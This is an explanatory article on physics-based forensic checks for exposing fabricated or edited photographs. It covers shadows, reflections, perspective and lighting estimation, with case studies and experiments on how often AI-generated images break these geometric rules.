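# Physical consistency checks for exposing fabricated images, audio and video

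## What a physical consistency check tests, and what a pass or a failure means

A physical consistency check tests whether a photograph, sound recording or video obeys physical law or agrees with an independent physical record. For example, light travels in straight lines, a thrown ball follows a predictable curve, and the sun has one known position in the sky for any given place and time. Anyone who fabricates or alters a recording has to get these details right, and examiners look for mistakes. Researchers developed the methods in the early 2000s to detect manipulated photos. Examiners now also apply them to the output of generators, the AI models that produce images, audio and video.

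In February 2004, when John Kerry was the front-runner for the Democratic presidential nomination, a photograph spread online that appeared to show him on stage with the actress Jane Fonda at a rally against the Vietnam War. Many veterans reviled Fonda for her wartime visit to Hanoi. The photograph carried a false Associated Press credit and took less than a week to spread from a message board on a right-wing website, according to Mail & Guardian's *Republican dirty tricks used doctored photo of Kerry* (2004). Someone had combined two pictures. Ken Light photographed Kerry in Mineola, New York, in June 1971. Snopes' *John Kerry* (2004) established that Owen Franken photographed Fonda in Miami Beach more than a year later. Light still had his negative, which showed Kerry without Fonda, but one website argued that Light's original was the hoax and that somebody had edited Fonda out.

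Physics played no part in exposing the composite of Kerry and Fonda. But Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, reasoned that people photographed on different occasions would be lit differently in a composite. Johnson and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting inconsistencies*, showed how to estimate the direction of a light source from a single image. The method works because the light striking a surface depends on how the surface faces the source, as Scientific American's *Digital Forensics* (2008) explains for lay readers. An examiner can estimate the direction for each person and compare the two. For Kerry and Fonda they differed by as much as 30 degrees, Farid said in PBS's *Profile* (2008), though a viewer could not tell by looking. Accounts of what prompted the work differ. PBS says it was a 2005 picture of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, with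 the light on opposite sides of the two actors. Longreads, introducing Kupferschmidt's (2026) profile of Farid, *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*, says it was the Kerry composite.

### Fabricated, edited and misattributed media

People call many different things fake, and which check can help depends on the kind of fake. A fabricated recording is wholly or partly the work of a generator or an editor, and someone presents it as a recording of a real event. In the most extreme cases, no original exists. *It’s International Fact-Checking Day. Refresh your AI identification skills* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an example, footage of bombings that never happened.

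Edited media start from genuine recordings, as the Kerry composite did. Most of the frame is a true record of some scene, so the examiner looks for a part that disagrees with the rest. A misattributed recording is genuine throughout, but someone has given it a false time, place or event. When mass protests broke out in Iran in late December 2025, videos of incidents in Greece from the month before circulated as footage of them, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026).

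Misattribution remains very common. For January to May 2026, ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 1,124 fact-checked claims that used old or out-of-context media, 880 that used AI-made images or videos or deepfakes, and 243 that used manipulated images or videos. These counts come from Google's index of published fact-checks, so they reflect what fact-checkers choose to investigate and are a poor guide to everything else online. The AI share has grown quickly. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checked media claims with data up to late 2023, found that AI-generated content was extremely rare for most of the period and suddenly became prominent at the end. By January 2026, EDMO (2026) was reporting that a record 252 of 1,605 European fact-checking articles, or 16%, dealt with content that AI had created or altered.

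### Internal checks, external checks and statistical detectors

An internal check uses only the recording. It may test whether all the shadows in a photograph are consistent with one sun, or whether a building's parallel edges converge in the picture as perspective requires. Most such tests on images assume a pinhole camera, in which light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through a tiny hole to a flat surface behind it. Ordinary lenses come close to this model, and examiners can correct for most of their distortion. Modern phones complicate these tests because they compute one picture from a short burst of frames.

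An external check compares the recording with an outside record. Sun tables give the sun's altitude (its angle above the horizon) and azimuth (its compass direction) for any place and minute. A weather archive shows whether it was raining. A power-grid log records small fluctuations in the mains frequency, which can also appear in a sound recording as variations in a faint electrical hum. These checks all need a claim to test, such as "this street, at noon, on this date", so an examiner can do much less with a clip that nobody has tied to a time or place.

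The Greek videos are consistent with the laws of optics, so they pass any internal check, and only outside evidence can expose a false caption. The Kerry composite has a contradiction within the frame, so an internal check can expose it. In a wholly generated scene, the shadows may be inconsistent with one another, or they may all fit a single sun position that is wrong for the claimed hour.

Journalists who verify footage rely heavily on external evidence to establish who took part, what happened, when and where. They search for earlier copies of the image, match landmarks and signs against satellite maps, estimate the time of day from the length of shadows, and consult flight and shipping trackers. An investigation can take days or weeks. Academic researchers in physics-based forensics have mostly asked a narrower question, whether one camera could have recorded this scene at one moment,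 and they use far less knowledge of the particular case. Farid needed only the composite to examine the Kerry picture, whereas a journalist could find both source photographs and note, as Snopes did, that news accounts of the 1971 rally did not list Fonda among the speakers.

Unlike both, statistical detectors look for traces that a camera, an editing program or a generator leaves in the pixels or the waveform, whatever the scene shows. PBS describes a news photograph of smoke over Lebanon in which the photographer had copied parts of the image to add more smoke. Farid's software found regions with matching pixels without using any information about how smoke behaves.

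Riess's *Illumination Analysis in Physics-based Image Forensics* compares statistical and physics-based methods. Statistical methods can run unattended on large batches and detect manipulation very well, particularly when a file has had little further processing. Physics-based methods hold up better to compression and downsizing, which matters for files that have passed through social media, but they need a scene with suitable features and usually a person to mark them. The two approaches are easy to combine. In PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025), Farid examines an AI-generated picture of four supposed hostages and finds a telltale noise pattern (statistical), no coherent vanishing point and shadows that fit no real light (both physical). Farid's explanation was that AI "fundamentally doesn’t model the physics and geometry of the world". That claim describes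 generators as of 2025, and it needs retesting with each new model. Signed metadata, which record a file's origin at the moment of capture, don't depend on how well generators model physics.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

In a genuine photograph of a scene lit by a single lamp, some position of the lamp accounts for every shadow. If no position does, either the photograph is not genuine or the scene was not lit by a single lamp. If one does, the photograph may be genuine, but it may also be a fabrication with consistent shadows.

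*Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2013) turned this into a procedure. For each shadow, the examiner marks the range of points on the object that could have cast it, and a computer then searches for a light position that satisfies all the marks. Marking a range guards against false contradictions caused by a blurred edge or a misplaced click. According to the paper, finding such a position shows only that the shadows are "physically plausible", while finding none is evidence of tampering.

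A fabricated image can pass the check by chance. In Kee and colleagues' simulated scenes, a randomly placed light had a median chance of 0.73 of satisfying a single shadow constraint, falling to 0.25 with three constraints, 0.10 with five and 0.01 with twenty. One consistent shadow is therefore almost no evidence that an image is authentic. For the test to catch 80% of composites, the two light directions had to differ by 100 degrees with 10 constraints, 35 degrees with 20 and 10 degrees with 50. On those figures, catching a 30-degree difference like the one between Kerry and Fonda would take somewhat more than 20 constraints.

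A forger can also design a fake to pass. Kee and colleagues altered a toy robot's shadow in a photograph by sliding it along the lines that run out from the light. The shadow ended up the wrong shape, but the test still found the scene consistent. They concede that an informed forger could run the same analysis before publishing. A staged scene can pass too, because its lighting is real. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Is That Photo a Fake?* reports that Farid found no sign of compositing in a 1963 photograph that interests Kennedy conspiracy theorists, and adds that the photograph "could have been staged".

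Bayes' rule puts a size on the asymmetry:

odds of fabrication after the check = odds before × P(result if fabricated) ÷ P(result if genuine)

Suppose a lighting check catches 80% of a certain kind of composite and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. A failure multiplies the odds of that kind of fabrication by 0.80 ÷ 0.01, or 80. A pass multiplies them by 0.20 ÷ 0.99, or about one fifth, which is useful but far from proof that the photograph is genuine. The check flags fabrications with consistent lighting only as often as it flags genuine photographs, so a pass does not change the odds of that kind of fabrication.

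A pass can still refute a specific accusation. Conspiracy theorists have argued that the shadows in a 1969 photograph of the Moon landing are physically impossible. Kee and colleagues marked eleven constraints in the photograph and found a region of light positions that satisfies them all. This answers the argument about the shadows, though it does not show where the photograph was taken.

### When the examiner is wrong

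The factor of 80 is based on a false alarm rate of 1%, and the actual rate depends largely on the examiner. No authentic scene failed in the simulations, but the computer supplied correct constraints. Kee and colleagues also gave five people an hour's training and a manipulated photograph to analyse. All five completed the task, but one used an invalid constraint and later agreed that it was invalid. A single mistake like that could make a genuine photograph fail the check.

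More often, a check goes wrong because it assumes something untrue of the scene. The shadow test assumes one dominant light, and a second lamp violates that assumption, though several shadows from one object will usually reveal the lamp. Estimating light from shading requires more assumptions. Riess collects cases where it fails: a synthetic ski suit does not scatter light as the model assumes, a flat façade faces only one way and so cannot be used to determine the light's direction, and the model does not cover a lamp behind the subject. If two people in a genuine photograph receive different mixtures of light from several lamps, their estimated lighting may not match, and a careless examiner will mistake the photograph for a composite.

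Public accusations tend to rest on weaker evidence than a physical consistency check. In August 2024 Donald Trump amplified a claim that AI had invented the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally near Detroit, and some accusers pointed out that Harris's plane did not reflect any crowd. FactCheck.org's *Harris Drew a Crowd in Detroit, But Detractors Spread Bogus Claim* (2024) reports that Farid built a 3D rendering of the plane, the crowd and the camera, in which even a large crowd took up "only a tiny sliver" of the reflection. The photograph broke no law of optics, though it looked wrong to people relying on their intuition about mirrors. Farid also ran two statistical models on the photograph and found no evidence of AI generation, and other photographs and videos showed the same crowd.

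The dispute over the winning World Press Photo of 2013 involved a subtler mistake. An analyst named Krawetz called the picture a composite, partly because of its shadows. The Independent reported that experts for the foundation, including Farid, called his analysis "flawed in its logic and conclusions". Their reasoning, reproduced in Unique Photo's *A Touch Too Much?*, was that lines from shadows to the objects that cast them should meet at one point, the image of the sun, but that this point doesn't show the sun's height. It can fall anywhere in the picture, even below the ground, depending on how the photographer stands relative to the sun. Another expert found "a fair amount of post-production" in the photograph, which had been edited but was not a composite.

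A reported violation is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The advantage of the physical approach is that others can check those assumptions by looking at the picture again. For example, they can check whether there was a second lamp or whether a shadow really belongs to a particular post.

### Reading the performance figures

Studies of detectors often use measures such as detection rate, false alarm rate and coverage. The detection rate is the share of fabricated recordings that a check catches, so a check that catches 80 out of 100 has a detection rate of 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags, so two flags among 100 genuine photographs make a rate of 2%. Coverage is the share of recordings to which a check applies. If only 30 out of 100 photographs contain usable shadows, a shadow check has 30% coverage, however accurate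 it is on those 30.

AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspect than a random real item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. At 0.9, the fake gets the more suspect score in nine out of ten such pairs, on average. AUC measures only this ranking and doesn't determine the score at which to raise an alarm, so a detector with a high AUC can still produce more false alarms than a newsroom or platform can handle.

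Suppose a platform receives a million photographs, 1,000 of them fabricated, and uses a shadow check with 30% coverage, an 80% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. If usable shadows are equally common in fabricated and genuine photographs, the check applies to 300 fabricated photographs and flags 240 of them. It also applies to 299,700 genuine ones and flags about 3,000. About one in thirteen flagged photographs is therefore fabricated, and 760 fabricated photographs are not flagged. Checking by hand would also be slow. Kee and colleagues' five newcomers spent an average of 30 minutes on one photograph, and at that pace the 300,000 photographs with usable shadows would take 150,000 hours.

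## Theory: the geometry that shadows, reflections and parallel lines must obey

The tests of shadows, reflections and parallel lines all follow from the straight paths that light takes through a pinhole camera.

Put the hole at the origin. Let Z be the distance straight ahead of the camera, X the distance to the right and Y the height above the camera. If the sensor sits a distance f behind the hole (the focal length), and we turn the picture the right way up, the point (X, Y, Z) appears at

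x = f X ÷ Z, y = f Y ÷ Z

measured from the centre of the image. Straight lines in the scene stay straight in the picture, because a line and the pinhole together lie in one flat plane, and that plane cuts the flat sensor along a straight line.

### Parallel lines

Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and a level camera stands 1.5 metres above the ground, midway between two rails that are 1.5 metres apart. Five metres ahead, the rails appear 150 pixels either side of the centre and 300 pixels below it. At 50 metres they are 15 pixels either side and 30 below, and at 500 metres they are 1.5 pixels either side and 3 below. They converge on (0, 0), their vanishing point.

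The same thing happens to any set of parallel lines. Start at a point P and move a distance t in the direction D. The horizontal image position is then

x = f (Px + t Dx) ÷ (Pz + t Dz)

As t grows, x approaches f Dx ÷ Dz and y approaches f Dy ÷ Dz. Neither limit depends on P, so all lines with direction D converge on one image point, their vanishing point. If D is parallel to the sensor, Dz = 0, so the lines stay parallel in the image and their vanishing point is at infinity.

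An examiner can test a photograph by extending several edges that are parallel in the real scene, such as the joints between floor tiles, and checking that they meet at one point. The examiner has to know that the edges really are parallel, because the sides of a tapering tower or the kerbs of a widening road would fail the test even in a genuine photograph.

A box or a room has edges in three perpendicular directions, which allows a further test. The vanishing points of these directions, measured from the image centre, are U, V and W. The directions D and E that vanish at U and V are perpendicular, so DxEx + DyEy + DzEz = 0. Multiplying by f² and dividing by DzEz gives U · V = −f², and likewise U · W = −f². Subtracting gives U · (V − W) = 0, so the line from the image centre to U is perpendicular to the side of the triangle joining V and W. The same holds at the other two corners, so the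 image centre is the point where the triangle's three altitudes cross.

Strictly, the construction finds the principal point, where the axis of the lens meets the sensor. Farid's *How to Detect Faked Photos* (American Scientist, 2017) explains that this point normally lies near the middle of the frame, so one far from the middle is suspicious unless someone has cropped the picture. The principal point can also reveal that someone has moved a person within the picture. Farid's *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection* describes estimating it from the circular outlines of a person's irises. Moving the person across the picture shifts the estimate by a proportional amount, so two people in a composite can yield two different principal points.

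### Mirror images

A flat mirror makes each object appear as far behind the glass as it is in front of it. The line from a point to its reflection is therefore perpendicular to the mirror, so all such lines are parallel. In the picture they must converge on a single vanishing point, unless they are parallel to the image plane (Dz = 0). When a level camera photographs a still lake, for example, the lines are vertical, so they stay parallel in the picture and every treetop appears directly above its reflection.

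O'Brien and Farid built a test on this in *Exposing Photo Manipulation With Inconsistent Reflections*. The examiner only has to mark matching points on an object and its reflection, and the test tolerates resizing, colour changes and lossy compression. If the mirror is rectangular, its edges give two more perpendicular directions, so the examiner can also find the principal point.

A forger who fakes a reflection by pasting in a flipped copy of the object will usually get it wrong, because a mirror shows the object from a different angle. For example, a bridge's reflection in a lake can show its underside when the direct view shows only its side. Tests that assume a flat mirror fail on curved reflectors, where the perpendicular to the surface changes from point to point, so the examiner needs a 3D model of the reflector's shape.

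### Shadows and the light point

A ray from a lamp that just grazes the corner of a box lands on the shadow of that corner, so the lamp, the corner and its shadow lie on one straight line. They also lie on a straight line in the photograph. If the examiner joins several shadow points to the points that cast them, every line must pass through the image of the lamp, called the light point, which often lies outside the frame.

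This argument holds for any surface the shadow falls on. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, gives the example of a street sign whose shadow falls partly on the front of a building. The line through a point in the shadow on the wall and the matching point on the sign still passes through the light point. The object casting the shadow can also lean, provided the examiner matches the right points.

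Quicker versions of the test use the direction of whole shadows on the ground, but they depend on the scene. Kee and colleagues mention an earlier method that required vertical objects and a flat ground plane. Under those conditions the sun casts parallel shadows, which converge in the image at a point on the horizon. If the camera is level, this point is directly below or above the light point. A leaning post or a sloping pavement changes the direction of a shadow, so a genuine photograph can fail the test.

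Farid told PetaPixel that shadows have "a lot in common with vanishing points". The sun's rays are practically parallel, so its light point is their vanishing point. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sun in the direction (0.5, 0.6, 1) has its light point at (500, 600). If the camera is level, the sun is about 28 degrees above the horizon, which an analyst can check against sun tables.

If the sun is behind the photographer's left shoulder, in the direction (−0.5, 0.6, −1), the formula gives a light point of (500, −600). The light point is low and to the right even though the sun is high and to the left, because dividing by a negative Dz reverses both signs. It marks the direction exactly opposite the sun, where the camera's own shadow would fall. Krawetz's critics relied on this geometry in the World Press Photo dispute.

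The order of the points along each line also changes. With the sun ahead, a line runs from the shadow through the caster to the light point, and with the sun behind, from the caster through the shadow to the light point. One light cannot produce both orders in the same picture. When the sun is exactly to one side, Dz is zero and the lines are parallel.

### A worked example

Suppose an examiner has marked the tips of three objects in a photograph and the shadow of each tip. Positions are in pixels from the image centre, with y pointing up, and the true light point is (500, 600).

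| Line | Caster tip | Shadow of tip | Slope | Height of the line at x = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−200, 100) | (−735, −282) | 382 ÷ 535 = 0.714 | 599.8 |
| B | (0, 133) | (−333, −178) | 311 ÷ 333 = 0.934 | 600.0 |
| C | (250, 42) | (147, −188) | 230 ÷ 103 = 2.233 | 600.3 |

All three lines pass within a pixel of the light point. The small differences come from rounding the marks to whole pixels.

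If a careless forger moves the shadow on line C 100 pixels to the left, to (47, −188), the slope of C falls to 230 ÷ 203 = 1.133. At x = 500 the line is then only 325 pixels high, and it misses the light point by 182 pixels. It now crosses A at about (1155, 1068) and B at about (1880, 1889), while A and B still cross near (500, 600), so no single point lies on all three lines.

With only A and the altered C, the examiner would have placed the light at (1155, 1068) and found no contradiction. Two lines always meet, at infinity if they are parallel, so the test needs at least three lines.

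Could a slip of the mouse explain the miss? An error in marking the shadow turns the line about the caster tip, so the shift at the light point is roughly

marking error × distance from tip to light point ÷ distance from tip to shadow

For the original line C these distances are 611 and 252 pixels, so a 2-pixel error in marking the shadow shifts the line by about 5 pixels, and the same error in marking the tip shifts it by about 7. The examiner would have to misplace the shadow by at least 75 pixels to produce a 182-pixel miss by accident. Marking errors matter much more when the shadow is short. If the tip and its shadow were only 25 pixels apart, a 2-pixel error would shift the line by almost 50 pixels.

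The points where the lines cross are less stable than the lines themselves. Lines A and B differ in direction by only 7.5 degrees, so a 2-pixel error in B's shadow moves line B by 3 pixels near the light point but moves its crossing with A by about 23 pixels. In *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, Farid warns of this problem with nearly parallel lines. Measuring how far each line passes from the best common point is safer than comparing the crossings.

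The video "Golden Eagle Snatches Kid", which tens of millions of people watched in 2012, fails this kind of test. It appears to show an eagle lifting a small child off a park lawn, but its makers had added a computer-generated eagle and child to real footage. According to American Scientist, the lines from the eagle's and child's shadows are inconsistent with the lines from the rest of the park. Conventional computer graphics calculate shadows from a 3D model of the scene, so a wholly rendered scene would pass. The makers of the eagle video had the harder task of matching the light in real footage.

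### Wedges for uncertain matches

The worked example has sharp tips, but real shadows often come from a shoulder, a bush or the edge of a roof, and it may be impossible to tell which point on the object cast a given point of shadow. The sun is also about half a degree wide in the sky, which adds roughly 9 millimetres of blur to a shadow's edge for every metre between the object and the surface.

Kee and colleagues therefore replace each line with a wedge. The examiner picks a point in the shadow and draws two lines from it that enclose every part of the object that could have cast the shadow there. The light point must lie inside this wedge.

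The method also uses attached shadows, which are the parts of an object that face away from the light. On a fold in a shirt, for example, the examiner marks the boundary between the lit and dark sides. The light point must lie on the lit side of a line along that boundary, which excludes half of the image plane.

Each edge of a wedge gives a linear inequality. If p is a point on the edge and n is a perpendicular pointing into the wedge, then the light point x must satisfy

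n · (x − p) ≥ 0

The tip of the object that cast the altered shadow at (47, −188) might be blurred. If it could be anywhere between (230, 42) and (270, 42), the left edge of the wedge requires 230(x − 47) − 183(y + 188) ≥ 0. At (500, 600), where A and B cross, the left-hand side is −40,014, so the photograph fails the check. If the tip could be anywhere between (170, 42) and (330, 42), the requirement becomes 230(x − 47) − 123(y + 188) ≥ 0, and the left-hand side at (500, 600) is +7,266. The point also meets the right edge's requirement, so the altered photograph passes.

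Wide wedges make genuine photographs less likely to be flagged as fake, but they also let some fakes pass. Kee and colleagues rotated an apple in a photograph without changing its shadow, and the apple still passed the check because its wedge was wide enough to include the true light point.

Dozens of marks may produce a hundred inequalities. To check whether any point satisfies them all, a computer can use linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. The program gives each inequality its own allowance s ≥ 0, relaxes it to n · (x − p) ≥ −s, and finds the light point x that minimizes the total of the allowances. If that total is zero, the point satisfies every inequality; otherwise, no point does. The program repeats the calculation with every inequality reversed, in case the light is behind the camera, and the photograph passes if either run reaches zero.

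When a photograph fails, the examiner also wants to know which shadows disagree. The program adds marks in random order until no light point fits, repeats this many times and keeps the smallest conflicting set it has found. Finding a set guaranteed to be the smallest could take exponentially long. In a composite of an angel figurine standing on a cloth, this method reduced 31 marks to a conflict between three shadows that anyone can check by eye: the wing's on the cloth, the cloth's on itself and the chin's on the neck.

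Sharp shadows in the right places can reveal a very small difference in the direction of the light. Kee and colleagues inserted a sphere from another scene, where the light differed by a median of 3.6 degrees, and eight marks were enough to expose it. That was a favourable case, and marks chosen at random did far worse in their simulations.

### How shading reveals the direction of the light

A person standing in open shade on a beach may cast no usable shadow, but the brightness of a face still varies with the direction of the light. A matte surface is brightest where it faces the light and darkens as it turns away. For a single distant light,

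I = R (N · L) + A

where I is the brightness, R is the share of light that the surface reflects, N is the direction the surface faces (its normal), L points towards the light and A is the background light that arrives from all around.

A single photograph does not usually show which way each bit of surface faces. Johnson and Farid's solution in 2005 was to use the outline of a rounded object. At the outline the surface is just turning out of view, so its normal lies in the plane of the picture, at right angles to the outline. If that normal makes an angle φ with the horizontal, and the material is the same all along, the formula becomes

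I = Lx cos φ + Ly sin φ + A

This has three unknowns, so three points with different normals are enough to solve it. Suppose the brightness is 0.80 where the outline faces right, 0.836 where it faces up and to the right at 45 degrees, and 0.50 where it faces straight up. Then Lx is 0.6, Ly is 0.3 and A is 0.2, so the light comes from the right, 27 degrees above the horizontal. In practice the examiner uses many points and takes the least-squares fit.

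The result is an angle in the plane of the picture, so it doesn't determine how far the light is in front of or behind the person. A specular highlight in the eye can supply the missing direction. A mirror-like surface reflects light at the same angle at which it arrives, so the direction to the light is L = 2 (V · N) N − V, where N is the surface normal, V points from the eye to the camera, and all three vectors have length one. A 3D model of the eye supplies N at the highlight. Johnson (2007), in *Lighting and Optical Tools for Image Forensics*, includes highlights in a set of forensic tools and acknowledges that each works only on some images.

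Shading gives a much less exact estimate of the light's direction than sharp shadows do. In *Handling Multiple Materials for Exposure of Digital Forgeries using 2-D Lighting Environments*, Riess, Unberath and colleagues (2016) photographed the same blue sweater on different sides of a person's body with the light fixed at 44 degrees. The estimates from the individual photographs were 74, 85 and 33 degrees. Each photograph showed only a narrow range of surface normals, and the fit was poorly determined outside that range. When they combined the three sets of normals, the estimate was 43 degrees.

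Using more of the outline helps only if the material stays the same. In one photograph the light came from the top right, but when the outline included both a black T-shirt and bare arms, the method placed the light at the bottom right because it treated the dark cloth as shade. Riess and colleagues corrected for this by finding places where two materials face the same way and rescaling one material until the brightnesses match. In 27 flash photographs, this cut the median error from 15.1 to 7.8 degrees. In 30 photographs under ordinary bulbs it made little difference, with an error of 12.6 degrees compared with 10.7 for the original method. The original method had an advantage in both comparisons because the researchers always gave it the single-material outline that turned out best.

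These errors affect each person's estimate separately. If both estimates can easily be off by 10 degrees, two people in a genuine photograph may well appear to differ by 15. A gap of 30 degrees, like the one between Kerry and Fonda, is harder to explain this way, but the examiner should still check that both outlines were suitable. The outlines have to exclude hair, beards, shiny materials, folds in clothing and shadows that the body casts on itself.

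### Lighting environments

Most places have more than one light source, and even outdoors the sky and nearby walls add to the sunlight. Johnson and Farid (2007) replaced the single light direction with a lighting environment, a short list of numbers that summarises the light arriving from all directions.

The numbers are weights on spherical harmonics, a standard set of patterns on a sphere. The simplest pattern is uniform, the next three vary smoothly from one side to the other, and later ones have more and finer patches. In principle, an exact description needs infinitely many patterns, but a matte surface needs very few because each point on it collects light from half the sphere around it, which averages away the detail. According to *A Signal-Processing Framework for Inverse Rendering*, the nine patterns up to the second order contain more than 99% of the energy.

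Finding all nine weights requires normals in three dimensions. On an outline, where the normals lie in the plane of the picture, several of the patterns vanish or merge and only five numbers remain:

E(φ) = a + b cos φ + c sin φ + d cos 2φ + e sin 2φ

Here E is the light that reaches a surface facing in direction φ. The first three terms have the same form as the single-light formula. The other two allow for lights on several sides and for the part of the outline that faces away from a lamp. The examiner fits the five coefficients separately for each person and compares the results. Darker skin or cloth reduces all five by the same factor, so their ratios matter more than their sizes.

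A photographed face makes it possible to recover all nine lighting coefficients, because a 3D model fitted to the face gives a surface normal at every point. The later paper *Exposing digital forgeries from 3-D lighting environments* extends the estimate to three dimensions from a single image. Farid writes in *Photo forensics from lighting environments* that fitting a 3D model to a photographed face is now largely a solved problem, though it can take time and manual work. The same approach can be used to compare generated faces with photographed ones.

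Different lights can produce the same shading on a matte surface. Ramamoorthi proved that matte surfaces completely cancel lighting patterns (spherical harmonics) of odd order above the first. No camera can recover these patterns from the shading on a matte face, so matching lighting estimates do not prove that two people stood under the same lights.

The shadow test still works with nearby lamps, because the lines meet at the image of the lamp. But the shading formulas assume parallel rays, which nearby lamps don't produce. In Riess and colleagues' experiment with bulbs 1.5 metres away, the direction of the light varied by up to 9.5 degrees between the middle of the subject and the edge of a 50-centimetre-wide region. Two people at different distances from one lamp can receive light from quite different directions, so an examiner could mistake a genuine photograph for a composite.

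When a scene has several lamps, the shadow test works only where one lamp clearly dominates, or on shadows that the examiner can assign to the same lamp. Comparing the lighting environments of two people can work with several lamps, but only if both people receive the same mixture of light.

For a distant light, the examiner can combine evidence from shading and shadows. *Exposing Photo Manipulation From Shading and Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2014) puts constraints from both into one linear program. A forger who slides a shadow along the correct lines must then also make the shading fit the same light point.

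### Lenses, panoramas and phones

Real lenses bend straight lines slightly, especially near the edges of the frame. A common approximation moves a point at distance r from the centre to distance r(1 + kr²), where k is a small constant for the lens. If this pulls points inwards by 2% at 1,000 pixels from the centre, the three lines in the worked example shift by less than 3 pixels at the light point. That is negligible compared with a 182-pixel miss, but it could matter where the marks are close together. The examiner can correct the distortion first or, as Kee and colleagues suggest, widen the wedges to allow for it.

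A panorama bends lines far more. In the usual cylindrical kind, horizontal position is proportional to the angle the camera has turned through. If the top of a long straight wall is at height H above the camera and distance Z at its nearest point, it stays at height f H ÷ Z all the way along in a pinhole picture. In the panorama its height is f H cos θ ÷ Z, where θ is the angle from the nearest point, so it curves down to half its height at 60 degrees. A genuine panorama will therefore fail the straight-line tests unless the examiner first converts it back to a flat projection. Even then, a person who walked during the sweep may appear in a different place from their shadow.

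Phones that merge a burst of frames can cause the same mismatch on a smaller scale if an object moves between frames and the software takes the object from one frame and its shadow from another. Some phones also reshape faces near the edge of a wide-angle shot, which moves marked points by amounts that no single lens correction can undo.

The shading tests are more vulnerable to phone processing because they depend on brightness as well as position. Most cameras apply a curve to the sensor's readings before saving the picture, and an examiner who knows the curve can reverse it. Many phones also brighten dark areas separately from light ones. The dark side of a face may then look lighter than the formula predicts, and the phone may adjust two people in the same genuine photograph differently.

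## Experiments on AI-generated images: geometry and lighting

Image generators learn from pictures and captions. Unlike conventional computer graphics, they do not build a 3D scene and trace light through it, so nothing in their design ensures that shadows are consistent with one light point or that parallel edges converge at one vanishing point. Researchers have measured how often generated images break these rules, first by marking images by hand and later by training classifiers.

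### Checking generated images by hand

People often overlook even glaring geometric errors in images, so Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, explored whether geometric analysis could expose images made by DALL·E 2, OpenAI's text-to-image model. Farid found that these images did not always follow the rules of perspective.

A month later, Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, studied lighting environments using images of spheres, because a sphere's surface normals can be calculated from each pixel's position inside the circular outline. Farid generated 50 images from the prompt "a photo of a concrete sphere in a garden" and found 50 photographs, mostly from garden-supply shops, through a similar web search. After dividing out overall brightness, Farid compared the median of each remaining lighting coefficient in the two sets. The medians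 agreed fairly well, with an R² of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The largest difference was in the pattern for light from both in front of and behind the camera, which was stronger in the generated images.

The lighting in an image can be typical overall but inconsistent from one object to another. Farid therefore generated ten images of gray matte spheres scattered in a garden and compared every pair among five spheres in each, 100 pairs in all. R² fell to 0.54 for the uniform pattern, 0.69 for the first-order patterns and 0.65 for the second-order ones. The generator may have made some spheres a darker gray than others, which could explain some of the disagreement in the uniform pattern. Farid did not repeat the comparison on photographs of several spheres, so it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from errors in the estimates. The lighting on real spheres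 in a garden would also differ slightly, because the ground and neighbouring spheres would reflect different light onto each one.

Farid expected physics-based analysis to help only until larger models learned to make images more physically consistent. He has since written that cast shadows and mirror reflections in generated images do not fully fit the perspective geometry of natural scenes, but that full consistency may be a matter of time.

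By 2024, the best generator in a similar study passed more often than it failed. Amped Software's *New Research on Shadows and Reflections Presented at WIFS 2024* describes a paper that its researchers presented at an IEEE workshop on information forensics, *Assessing shadows and reflections consistency in AI-generated images*. The researchers made 150 visually credible images with Midjourney, Dall-E and Fooocus and analysed the shadows and reflections by hand. Dall-E and Fooocus "had a tough time" with both. For Midjourney, 16 of 40 images with shadows and 4 of 10 with reflections were inconsistent, or 40% of each group. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals for these inconsistency rates are wide, at about 26% to 55% for shadows and 17% to 69% for reflections.

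If a shadow check catches 40% of generated images and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs, failing the check multiplies the odds that an image is fabricated by 40, while passing multiplies them by about 0.6. The 1% is an assumption, because all 150 images in the study were generated and it could not measure a false alarm rate. The researchers had also made the images themselves, and people who know that an image is fake may keep looking until they find a shadow that fails the check.

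Amped Software has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Authenticate, a forensic program with filters for checking shadows and reflections. The reflection filter came out of this research. Amped Software's *Amped Authenticate Update 35625* (2024) demonstrates the filter on an image whose reflection passes at first. The user then notices that a lower eyelash does not line up with its reflection and adds a wedge for it, and no vanishing point fits all the wedges. Adding marks is a reasonable way to find an error, but each one could be misplaced, especially on something as small as an eyelash, and a misplaced mark could make a genuine photograph fail. The company also found that generators had particular difficulty when several objects appeared in the same mirror.

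Amped acknowledges that AI-based detectors perform best on deepfakes, according to Forensic Focus' *Detect Deepfakes In Amped Authenticate With The Diffusion Model Deepfake Filter*. The company advises users to then check the shadows and reflections in flagged images.

### Classifiers that receive only geometry

Marking images by hand is too slow for large collections. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2024), Sarkar, Mai and colleagues instead trained classifiers to look for geometric errors. They had to block a shortcut, because a classifier that receives the whole image can succeed by using statistical traces in the pixels without learning any geometry.

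Sarkar and colleagues began with 400,000 interior and 125,000 outdoor photographs. Captioning models described each photograph, and a generator made an image from the description, so the two sets covered the same subjects. The team then trained an ordinary image classifier, which they call a prequalifier, to distinguish the photographs from images generated by Kandinsky-v3. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.99 on interiors.

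For the hard tests, the team kept only the images on which the prequalifier did no better than chance (the "unconfident" set) or gave the wrong answer (the "misclassified" set). Of 315,000 generated interiors in the test set, only 13,840 (about 4%) were unconfident and 5,756 (about 2%) were misclassified.

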